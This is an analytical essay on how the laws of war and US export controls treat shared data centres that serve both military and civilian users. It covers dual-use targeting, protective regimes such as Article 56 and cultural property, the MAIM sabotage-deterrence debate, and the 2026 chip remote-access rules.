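Hathaway and colleagues studied the American-led air campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria to find out how often armed forces hit shared objects. Their main source was the press releases, daily at first and later less frequent, in which US Central Command listed its strikes. The releases from October 2014 to December 2018 contained 9,611 entries covering 32,376 separate targets.

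The researchers used software to reduce the words in each entry to their stems and remove verbs, numbers and place names, which left a list of target terms. They sorted the terms by hand into fifteen categories, one for purely military targets, such as fighters, tanks and weapons stores, and fourteen for objects that civilians also use, including bridges, homes, oil wells, banks and telecoms sites. They accepted the military's descriptions. They coded an "ISIS well head" as oil infrastructure, but if a press release called a building an ISIS headquarters, they coded it as military even if it might also have been a school.

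Purely military targets were the most common. Among the shared categories, vehicles ranked first and transport infrastructure second in both Mosul and Raqqa, the two largest battles. Homes ranked third in Mosul but sixth in Raqqa, where many residents had left before the battle. Across the campaign, vehicles that the releases did not identify as military appeared more than 3,000 times, and "terrain" appeared more than 300 times. Hospitals, schools and religious sites did not appear.

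The paper also examines more than 1,300 internal assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Azmat Khan, a journalist and co-author, obtained by suing the Pentagon. Compared with more than 190 strike videos and with interviews at the sites, these assessments show that coalition aircraft did hit sites in the missing categories, including schools and medical facilities. In 2017 an American special operations unit dropped three 2,000-pound bombs on the Tabqa Dam, Syria's largest, although it was on a no-strike list. The bombs started a fire in the control room and damaged the pumps. The daily strike releases never named the dam as a target, and internal records called the target "terrain denial".

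For these reasons the authors treat their figures as a conservative estimate. The vehicle category may instead make the figures too high, since the authors accept that many of the cars and lorries were probably in ISIS's hands. The figures show that public descriptions of targets often left out civilian use, but not how many strikes were unlawful or how many a commander would have cancelled if the civilian parts had counted.

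The casualty files show a more basic problem, that the attackers often didn't know what they were hitting. In January 2017, surveillance of a suspected ISIS building in west Mosul showed three children on the roof. The coalition reclassified it as a weapons factory that civilians also used, judged that the possible deaths of the children were proportionate, and bombed it. Khan, reporting on the ground, found that it was a family home. In another case, the coalition bombed a former wheat mill near Tal Afar as a weapons factory. A source said afterwards that ISIS had also used it to distribute rations to civilians. Better proportionality rules would not have helped in Mosul, because the assessment relied on false information.

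Hathaway and colleagues first propose that the United States learn how civilians use an object before attacking it, through satellite images, household surveys, open sources and reporting on the ground. They also want it to track what happens after the object is destroyed. The military's records covered deaths and injuries caused directly by weapons, but generally not illnesses caused by the loss of a water plant. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included new teams to study the civilian environment, but by 2025 its new leadership had signalled that it would cut this work back.

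Their legal proposals would require attackers to count the lost civilian use of a shared object, foreseeable knock-on effects, and the harm that builds up over many attacks. Attackers also could not target industries merely because they earn money for a war. Khan, a journalist, took no part in the proposals. Governments have already accepted some of this in principle. By May 2025, 88 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities that commits their forces to take foreseeable indirect effects into account.

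Counting harm over many attacks would matter for cloud computing. A strike on one of three data centres may cause little lasting harm if customers can move to the other two, but strikes on all three may leave them nowhere to go. An attacker who assesses each strike separately could describe all three as minor. The proposed improvements in intelligence would help less, because surveys and aerial video can show who lives in a house or gets food from a mill, but not whose software is running on a server.

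### Judging the building, never the company

Ukraine's strikes on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raise the question of what counts as one target. From mid-July 2026, drones hit more than twenty of the company's warehouses. The first wave killed eight employees and injured more than 70. By 5 August, Deutsche Welle estimated that the company had lost 17 to 22 per cent of its storage space.

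President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the first warehouses supplied sanctioned components for drones and navigation equipment. Schmitt wrote in his Just Security primer that, if this was true and destroying them offered a definite military advantage, those warehouses were military objectives. He added that evidence about one warehouse did not settle the status of another. After more than twenty strikes, Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, applied this rule to the whole campaign in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026).

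Khachatryan argues that a company can never be a military objective. The legal definition covers objects and their circumstances at the time of attack, and does not mention owners or brands. Protocol I also forbids an attacker to treat clearly separate military objectives as one. Lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air defence network together because they perform one military function, but the Wildberries warehouses have only a shareholder in common. An attacker may learn from warehouses it has already checked, but Wildberries has about 200 major sites, and it would take a great deal of current evidence to establish a pattern strong enough to justify hitting an unchecked one.

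Zelensky also described the strikes as "long-range sanctions", and Khachatryan objects to the logic behind the phrase. Governments impose sanctions on companies, banks and whole sectors, often because their taxes help pay for a war. Poland sanctioned Wildberries on this ground in 2022, calling it Russia's largest taxpayer. An air force must justify striking each building by its military role, and most lawyers do not accept tax revenue as such a role. If other governments copied the idea, they could pick targets from their sanctions lists, since they already have an official account of how each sanctioned company contributes to the enemy's war.

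He also distinguishes a marketplace from a supply depot. Independent sellers offer drone parts and body armour on Wildberries to anyone who wants them. A warehouse is in military use if parts are passing through it to the army, but not merely because it stocks parts a soldier might buy. Khachatryan says that Ukraine has alleged only that the site lists useful items. This seems too strong, since he also reports Zelensky's claim that the centres were involved in supplying the Russian military. Public statements do not make clear whether Ukraine had evidence for each building.

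As further evidence that Ukraine was targeting the company, Khachatryan points to a cyber operation in August that disrupted its payments and customer service, neither of which is connected to drone parts. He says this fell short of an attack on any reading, because the systems recovered within days. That is right under the Tallinn Manual, which he cites, but less certain under the broadest national position that Biggio and Kastelic record, which covers temporary and reversible loss of service.

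His reasoning applies to cloud companies, so an attacker must also judge their buildings one at a time. But data centres are harder to separate than warehouses, because the provider designs them to take over each other's work. If an army runs one system across three sites so that any of them can replace the others, the three buildings share a military function, and an attacker could reasonably assess them together. The provider's other buildings in the same city would still be civilian unless the attacker had evidence that the army used them or was about to.

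## The view that computing facilities should be off limits to attack

Even under the Red Cross's reading of the law, an attacker may destroy a hall full of civilian servers if the military machines among them are important enough. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, would go further. It responded to the strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites by saying that data centres should not be lawful targets.

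SMEX says that governments, operators and the companies that lease space must take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets, by which it means a firewall between military and civilian use. It concedes that military work can make a site a lawful target, so it wants armies kept out of data centres as much as it wants data centres protected from attack. It also thinks that destroying a data centre today probably harms civilians far more than it helps the attacker, but that this may change. The balance may already be different for clusters that train military AI.

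SMEX's director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centres with the electric grid, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that power stations have no general immunity from attack.

Others want to define when computing facilities may be attacked instead of banning all attacks on them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call for treaties or norms that state when models, data, computing platforms and staff qualify as military objectives, with thresholds for shared use. They worry that a university or company could become a target because someone else put its work into a weapon. With a threshold, however, attackers would also know when they may strike, so some sites now protected by doubt about their status would lose that protection.

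So far, governments have only been asked to discuss the issue. In July 2026 the Red Cross asked states at the UN's Global Mechanism, a forum on cyber security, to examine better protection for data centres, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). ICT4Peace proposes a process like the one that produced the Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 text on private military companies, to settle the duties of armies and cloud providers towards civilians.

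### The rule for dams and nuclear power stations

Governments have already given a few kinds of object more protection than the ordinary targeting rules provide. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations that may release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. The ban applies even if the site is a military objective, however large the military advantage. Zeith and Giorgou (2022), two Red Cross lawyers, stress in *Dangerous forces* that the word "may" requires the attacker to establish that the risk is absent. The rule also protects military targets at or near the site if hitting them could release the same forces.

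A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it. Occasional supply is not regular, and significant support has a real effect on the operation. Direct support is close and immediate, which excludes powering an arms factory or feeding a national grid that the army also uses. Even after a station loses its special protection, an attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. The defender must try to keep troops and weapons away from the plant, except those needed to defend it. States outside the Protocol have a looser duty under customary law to take particular care.

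The rule in Article 56 does not fit data centres, because a burning server hall releases nothing comparable to floodwater or radiation. People may die when a hospital loses its records, but that harm comes from an interrupted service, as it does when bombs hit a coal-fired power station, which Article 56 does not cover. The Red Cross recommends extending the rule to chemical plants and refineries, which are also dangerous because of what they can release.

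The test for losing protection would transfer better, since it tolerates some military use. Suppose again that an army rents 20 of the 1,000 servers in a hall. Keeping personnel files there does not directly support operations. If the army runs targeting software there every day, the support is regular and direct. It could also be significant, even though the army uses only 2 per cent of the machines, because the test depends on the effect on the operation. The attacker would then have to rule out other ways of ending the use. For power stations, Zeith and Giorgou suggest disabling the part of the network that carries electricity to the military user. The equivalent here would be to cut the army's data link or block its accounts.

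A cloud provider could plausibly argue that pooled servers used for general storage resemble a power grid and so never give direct support to a military operation. The argument is not plausible for servers running software that selects targets, because the operation uses that software's output directly.

In *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Janakan Muthukumar warns that a loose reading of the exception would let an attacker rely on general claims that a plant had been militarised. He would require evidence about the particular facility, a written assessment before the strike, and reversible methods where they work. All three requirements would suit computing, where an account suspension can often be reversed, unlike fire damage.

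### The rule for cultural property

The *Second Protocol to the 1954 Convention for Protection of Cultural Property* (1999) offers "enhanced protection" to sites that meet three conditions. The site must be cultural heritage of the greatest importance for humanity, national law must already give it the highest level of protection, and nobody may use it for military purposes or to shield military sites. The third condition also requires the state that controls the site to declare that it will not be used in these ways. A committee of member states decides which sites to list.

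Once a site is listed, opposing forces must not attack it, and the state that holds it must not use the site or its immediate surroundings in support of military action. The committee can suspend or cancel the protection. The site also loses it if its use makes it a military objective, but only for as long as that use lasts. Even then, an attack must be the only feasible way to end the use. The order to attack must come from the highest operational level of command, after a warning and a reasonable period for the other side to stop, unless immediate self-defence leaves no time for these steps.

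No shared data centre could qualify under a copy of this rule, because a single military tenant would break the third condition. The ban on military use of the surroundings would probably also exclude a civilian building on a campus where the army rents the hall next door. The rule would suit a data centre that does no military work, such as one that a health ministry runs for patient records. It would reward the separation that SMEX wants, but governments would need a new treaty because patient records are not cultural heritage.

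The warning period would gain an attacker less at a data centre than at a monastery, because soldiers who leave a monastery lose a position, while an army that moves its software to another data centre may lose only a few minutes. The civilians in the first building would be safe, which is the purpose of the warning, but the attacker would have gained almost nothing and would have reason to skip the warning next time.

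### A red cross for data

Armies must respect and protect hospitals, military medical units and the Red Cross, which includes not interfering with their work as well as not attacking them. Deleting or encrypting patient records breaks this rule, whether or not a government considers data an "object". A medical unit can lose this protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to harm the enemy, but the enemy must first give a warning.

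A painted red cross shows, in peacetime and in war, that a hospital or medical unit is legally protected. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) describes the Red Cross project to do the same for servers and data. The digital emblem would be an authenticated marker that software can read. It would not block intrusions or create new legal protection. The authorities responsible for each hospital or medical unit would decide when to display it, without approval from a central body. Attackers could check for the marker without revealing their presence, because the risk of exposure might otherwise deter them from checking.

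The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, opened a working group on the emblem in July 2025. The Red Cross wants states to write the emblem into law once the standards exist, perhaps by amending an existing treaty. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, has pledged its support, which matters because hospitals and aid agencies often rely on such companies' systems.

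This model comes closest of the three to a partial exemption inside a shared machine. A clinic could mark its records while the army's files on the same server stayed unmarked, and a cyber unit that got into the server could tell them apart. The marker offers little protection against a missile, which would destroy both sets of files. It also covers only medical and humanitarian work, not banks, schools or tax offices. D'Cunha and Vignati note that engineers could digitise other protective signs, including the three orange circles that mark dams and nuclear stations. A sign for civilian computing in general would be technically similar, but states would first have to agree on the protection it would mark.

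### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want some data centres to remain open to attack. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name that recalls nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals could not trust that state's promises, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would race ahead.

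Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that sabotage is feasible because the largest AI data centres need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The threatened sabotage would escalate from covert interference in a training run to, as a last resort, physical destruction. For a shared cluster, the early steps resemble a partial exemption because corrupting one training run can leave other customers' work unaffected, while physical destruction would shut down the whole cluster.

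An attacker would decide which sites to spare by the project they host. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their clearest line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without people. A data centre that serves clinics or an army's payroll office would be safe, while a company's training cluster with no military tenant could be the first target. Article 52 works almost the other way round, because it depends on an object's contribution to military action. An attacker would have to argue that the finished system was intended for military use. If the two countries were at peace, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force would also apply. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power. They quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who take the opposite view in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* and call the threat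 "unilateral and coercive".

Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should want companies to build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Delaney adds that they should want companies to stop short of the strongest cyber security, so that rivals can see what is going on and can use a cyberattack instead of a missile.

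Remote siting and weaker security suit a site that only trains AI models but are a poor fit for a shared one. Putting a shared cluster in a desert protects people nearby, but an attack would still cut off service to its customers elsewhere. Weaker security would also expose other users of the network, such as banks and clinics, to any intruder.

Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development would work. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mainly contrasts AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps that a rival may not see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that governments would struggle to observe each other's progress. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild a data centre or move the training, and might retaliate.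 They also observed that governments regarded missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". Iran's attacks in March have weakened that point, though they took place in an ongoing war and not between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They add that vague threats can deter, as American threats to respond to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure seem to do. Rehman and colleagues raise the harder problem that a state loses its project whether it stops or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and raise its cost, which is a weaker claim than that the threat of sabotage would deter the state.

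Better defences could also undermine the scheme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if they make covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles remains. Attackers would then lose the milder options that spare a shared site's other customers.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, with China making the threat and the United States leading in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then do enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplied together, these give the mechanism about a 25 per cent chance of working. The inputs are his own judgements, but they show that even a sympathetic analyst thinks it is more likely to fail.

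In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor its rival could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would be dangerously suspicious of the other. He proposes that both formally promise not to pre-empt the other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also favour resilience.

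Mazarr's pledge would rule out attacks meant to slow AI research, but not wartime attacks on a centre that runs targeting software. His call for dispersal and concealment could make civilians less safe. If a government spreads its AI work across ordinary commercial sites, more civilian buildings will have a military use, and attackers will find it harder to tell which ones.

### Would protection attract armies?

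The main objection to any immunity is that armies would move into the protected buildings, because a data centre that no one may attack would be the best place to run targeting software.

The nuclear rule gives this objection some support. Article 56 protects military targets near a reactor as well as the reactor itself, and it only requires the parties to a conflict to try to keep soldiers away. Muthukumar lists military presence near the reactor units among the dangers at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russia occupies, along with shelling and repeated loss of outside power. However, the effect of the law is hard to isolate in this case, because an enemy would hesitate to shell a reactor even if no treaty existed.

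Armies already share data centres with civilian users for the scale and hardware that commercial providers offer, even though the buildings have no immunity from attack. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, adds that governments increasingly require providers to keep sensitive public data inside the country, and contractors who want government work must do the same. Defence suppliers, accountants and logistics firms therefore end up using the same few buildings. Immunity would give armies another reason to share, but nobody has measured how strong it would be compared with the existing ones.

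Whether protecting data centres would encourage armies to use them depends on how the rule is written. A flat ban on attacks would give armies a reason to move in. The cultural property rule removes much of that incentive, because military use ends the protection, and the 1999 Protocol also requires states to make such use of a listed site a crime. These deterrents work only if someone notices the military use. A gun on a monastery roof is easy to see, but even a provider's own staff may not know that a military customer is using its pooled servers. Without inspections, a false declaration that a data centre has no military users would protect it as well as a true one.

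## Export controls on the whole customer or only on dangerous uses

Like an attacker, a government that exports AI chips has trouble finding out who uses a pooled server and for what, but it can set terms before the machines arrive. It can refuse to supply a customer for any purpose, or it can sell chips for civilian use, forbid military use and try to check compliance. The United States has done both with chips for China, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

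### Refusing the customer

The best-known American restriction on exports to a whole customer is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes and people that the US government believes act against American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods covered by the export regulations needs a licence, usually even for ordinary goods that other buyers can get without one. In many cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. A listing applies to everything a company does, so if a listed maker of military radar also makes hospital scanners, its suppliers need a licence for the scanner parts too.

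The military end-user rule applies to a few countries, including China and Russia. It requires a licence for certain goods if the seller knows that they are for a military use, such as building or repairing weapons, or if the buyer is a military end user. This term covers armed forces, national police, intelligence services and any organisation whose work supports military uses. A private company that repairs army lorries could be one, and its purchases for its other business would then also need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security names some military end users, but sellers must also check buyers who are not on its list. The Bureau's *Control Policy* (2024) contains the text of both instruments.

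A listed company can still buy through a subsidiary that the list does not name. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to stop this by extending its lists to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. According to Kharon, a sanctions data company, the rule counted indirect stakes and added together the stakes of different listed owners. It would have covered a subsidiary owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. Washington suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China.

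The main argument for applying export controls to the whole customer is that computing power is fungible. Suppose a Chinese company owns 2,000 chips and uses 1,500 for its online shop and 500 for a military contract. If it rents another 1,500 in Malaysia for the shop, it can use all 2,000 of its own for the military contract. An inspector in Malaysia would find only shopping software. The argument fails if the military work doesn't need more chips, but it is persuasive while chips are scarce.

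Companies can also hide their links with armed forces. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company near Beijing that the US Commerce Department had approved to buy advanced chips. Reporters found no staff or office equipment in its building. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front for associated companies. The department's approval of New Matrix is evidence against relying on customer checks of any kind.

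A test based on a company's home country is blunter but easier to apply, because a company's headquarters and ultimate parent seldom change and usually appear in public registers, whereas the work on a pooled server can change by the hour. The Bureau has used this test for advanced chips since October 2023, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same restrictions as its parent. However, the test treats a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese missile institute alike.

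### Selling for civilian use

The case for selling to civilian customers starts with market share. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees the Bureau, similarly defended licensed sales in January 2026, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Engineers who train models on Nvidia's chips and software also have a reason to keep buying from the company.

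Sales can also give Washington leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw licences from a customer who depends on them. It has little to take away from a customer it already refuses to supply. This leverage depends on the other government letting its companies become dependent, and Beijing is aware of the risk. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that China is reluctant to rely more on American technology, and that officials want companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

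Controls can also strain relations with friendly countries, as the Biden administration found with its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau, could expect refusal. Every other country, including allies such as Poland and Israel, had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which its government could up to double by making security commitments to Washington. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

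Civilian purpose made little difference within a national allocation. A Polish hospital and a Polish arms maker would have drawn on the same total. Companies and partner governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026.

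Supporters of licensed sales also argue that such sales weaken the incentive to smuggle. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, according to CNA's sources, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers had turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. Legal supply should lower such prices, but they rose while Washington was granting licences because Beijing was holding up the imports. Legal H200 imports would also have left a market for smuggled servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained under American controls and cost more than 20 million yuan.

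### Licensed sales of the H200

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse applications, but it now considers them case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at 20,919 TPP.

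Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The computing power of a chip's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, but only to check that the chips perform as the exporter described.

Other conditions concern use. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence purpose or customer, and that no such customer will have remote access to them. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and how it secures the building. If the buyer rents out computing, the Bureau wants the names of all intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

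The rule also restricts what a buyer that rents out computing may do with models trained on the chips. The buyer may not give a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless the Bureau agrees. It also may not let a military user run an algorithm trained on the chips. Taken literally, these terms would stop a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba has done with many of its models.

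This is a partial exemption, based on use, from what had been a near-total ban, and it depends mainly on promises. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the information about remote users comes from the buyer.

Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there still qualify for case-by-case review. The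 January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chips sent to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Nvidia has not publicly explained why. CNA's sources said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules.

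Beijing has kept most of the chips out of the mainland, so there has been little chance to see whether the American conditions keep military users away.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As controls later tightened and Chinese imports fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

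The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from a restricted country. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The restricted countries are Macau and the members of country group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran.

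The National Law Review worked out how much hardware the threshold represents:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is a fixed number, so each faster generation of chips brings smaller clusters under the rule. It is also low compared with what Washington was prepared to let companies buy outright. Cybernews cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, which together have over 500 times the computing power at which renting now needs a licence.

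The Bureau says that computing on this scale can train and run models that help to develop weapons or support cyber-espionage. But section 744.24 depends on where a tenant comes from and how much it rents. A Chinese hospital network and a Chinese weapons designer that each rent 800 H100s in Malaysia trigger the same requirement. If the weapons designer rents 700, it does not trigger the requirement, although the Entity List or the military end-user rule may still restrict the sale. The army of a country outside the restricted group could rent any amount without triggering it.

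The rule is a partial exemption from a ban on supplying any data centre that has Chinese customers. An operator can keep its non-Chinese tenants and its smaller Chinese ones without a licence. If its Chinese business exceeds the threshold, the licence requirement covers all new chips for the data centre, including those for other tenants. A tenant using 1,000 of 50,000 chips could delay the next delivery for all the others. The American reading of the law of war has a similar effect on a building with one military tenant.

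It is unclear whether the 12 million threshold applies to each company or to all of them combined. The rule's opening summary refers to "companies" and its explanation of the new section to "an entity", and law firms have paraphrased it both ways. If it applies to the combined total, two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites, because the Bureau adds up the computing in "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. A digital link is enough, and most large clouds work this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves customers from restricted countries. That would split a cloud by nationality but would not in itself separate military from civilian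 users.

### Who must find out, and what happens in doubt

The chip supplier must ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt. Under the law of armed conflict, by contrast, a building that normally serves civilians is presumed to be protected when there is doubt. Questions about ownership are easier to answer than questions about use, since an operator is more likely to know who owns a tenant than what the tenant's software does.

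Operators must also check whom their tenants serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The operator would have to know about this work even if it were ordinary business, such as selling a translation model to a Chinese retailer.

The rule can apply to chips already abroad when their use changes. If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, the Bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even if the current owner had no part in the original import. Article 52 similarly makes a building's status depend on its use at the time.

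The Bureau announced at the same time that an older control, section 744.23, already covered part of the rental trade. That section requires a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" from a restricted country. In the Bureau's view, this has always included chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. Nvidia told operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole* in Tom's Hardware.

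The older test is based on the share of a site's computing power that a customer uses, and the new one on the amount, so they apply to different sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese company without meeting either test, but renting 2,000 would exceed the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to the same company would stay under that threshold, but the older control would apply because the company used 60 per cent of the site.

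### Exemptions within the rule

Only one exemption in the rule depends on what the computing is for. Data centres may provide any amount of computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank and suggest products or posts. The Bureau says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must do nothing else and must not generate text, images, video or software, so a shop's recommender that also wrote product descriptions would not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's preamble appears to give operators serving these systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exemption.

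This is the closest the rule comes to sparing civilian use inside a shared cluster. It is also where fungibility matters most. The Chinese company in the earlier example could rent the 1,500 chips in Malaysia for shop recommendations, report them accurately, and move its own chips to the military contract.

Section 744.24 does not cover computing inside the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have never left the country, so the rule does not limit how much time a Chinese company may rent on them.

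A separate part of the rule requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that the Bureau considers more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, the product, the quantity and the destination. The exemption covers only this requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import its chips without a licence, but its supplier needs one if the data centre there rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

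Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, most shipments need a licence, but the Bureau presumes that it will approve them. No licence is necessary if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved parties, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), though section 744.24 still applies. Washington is using a whole-customer approach here to exempt named organisations from the destination control rather than restrict them. A listed data centre that takes an unlisted tenant could lose the exemption if the Bureau regards tenants as end users.

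Data centres that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not get one may face "future export restrictions". The Bureau has not published criteria for the case-by-case decisions or said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

The rule also ended an exemption that approved whole sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created a validated end-user programme for data centres abroad. According to the trade publication Capacity, applicants had to submit a detailed security plan and, once approved, send regular reports and accept inspections. The AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into one authorisation for companies building worldwide and another for sites in particular countries.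 Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that global operators had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

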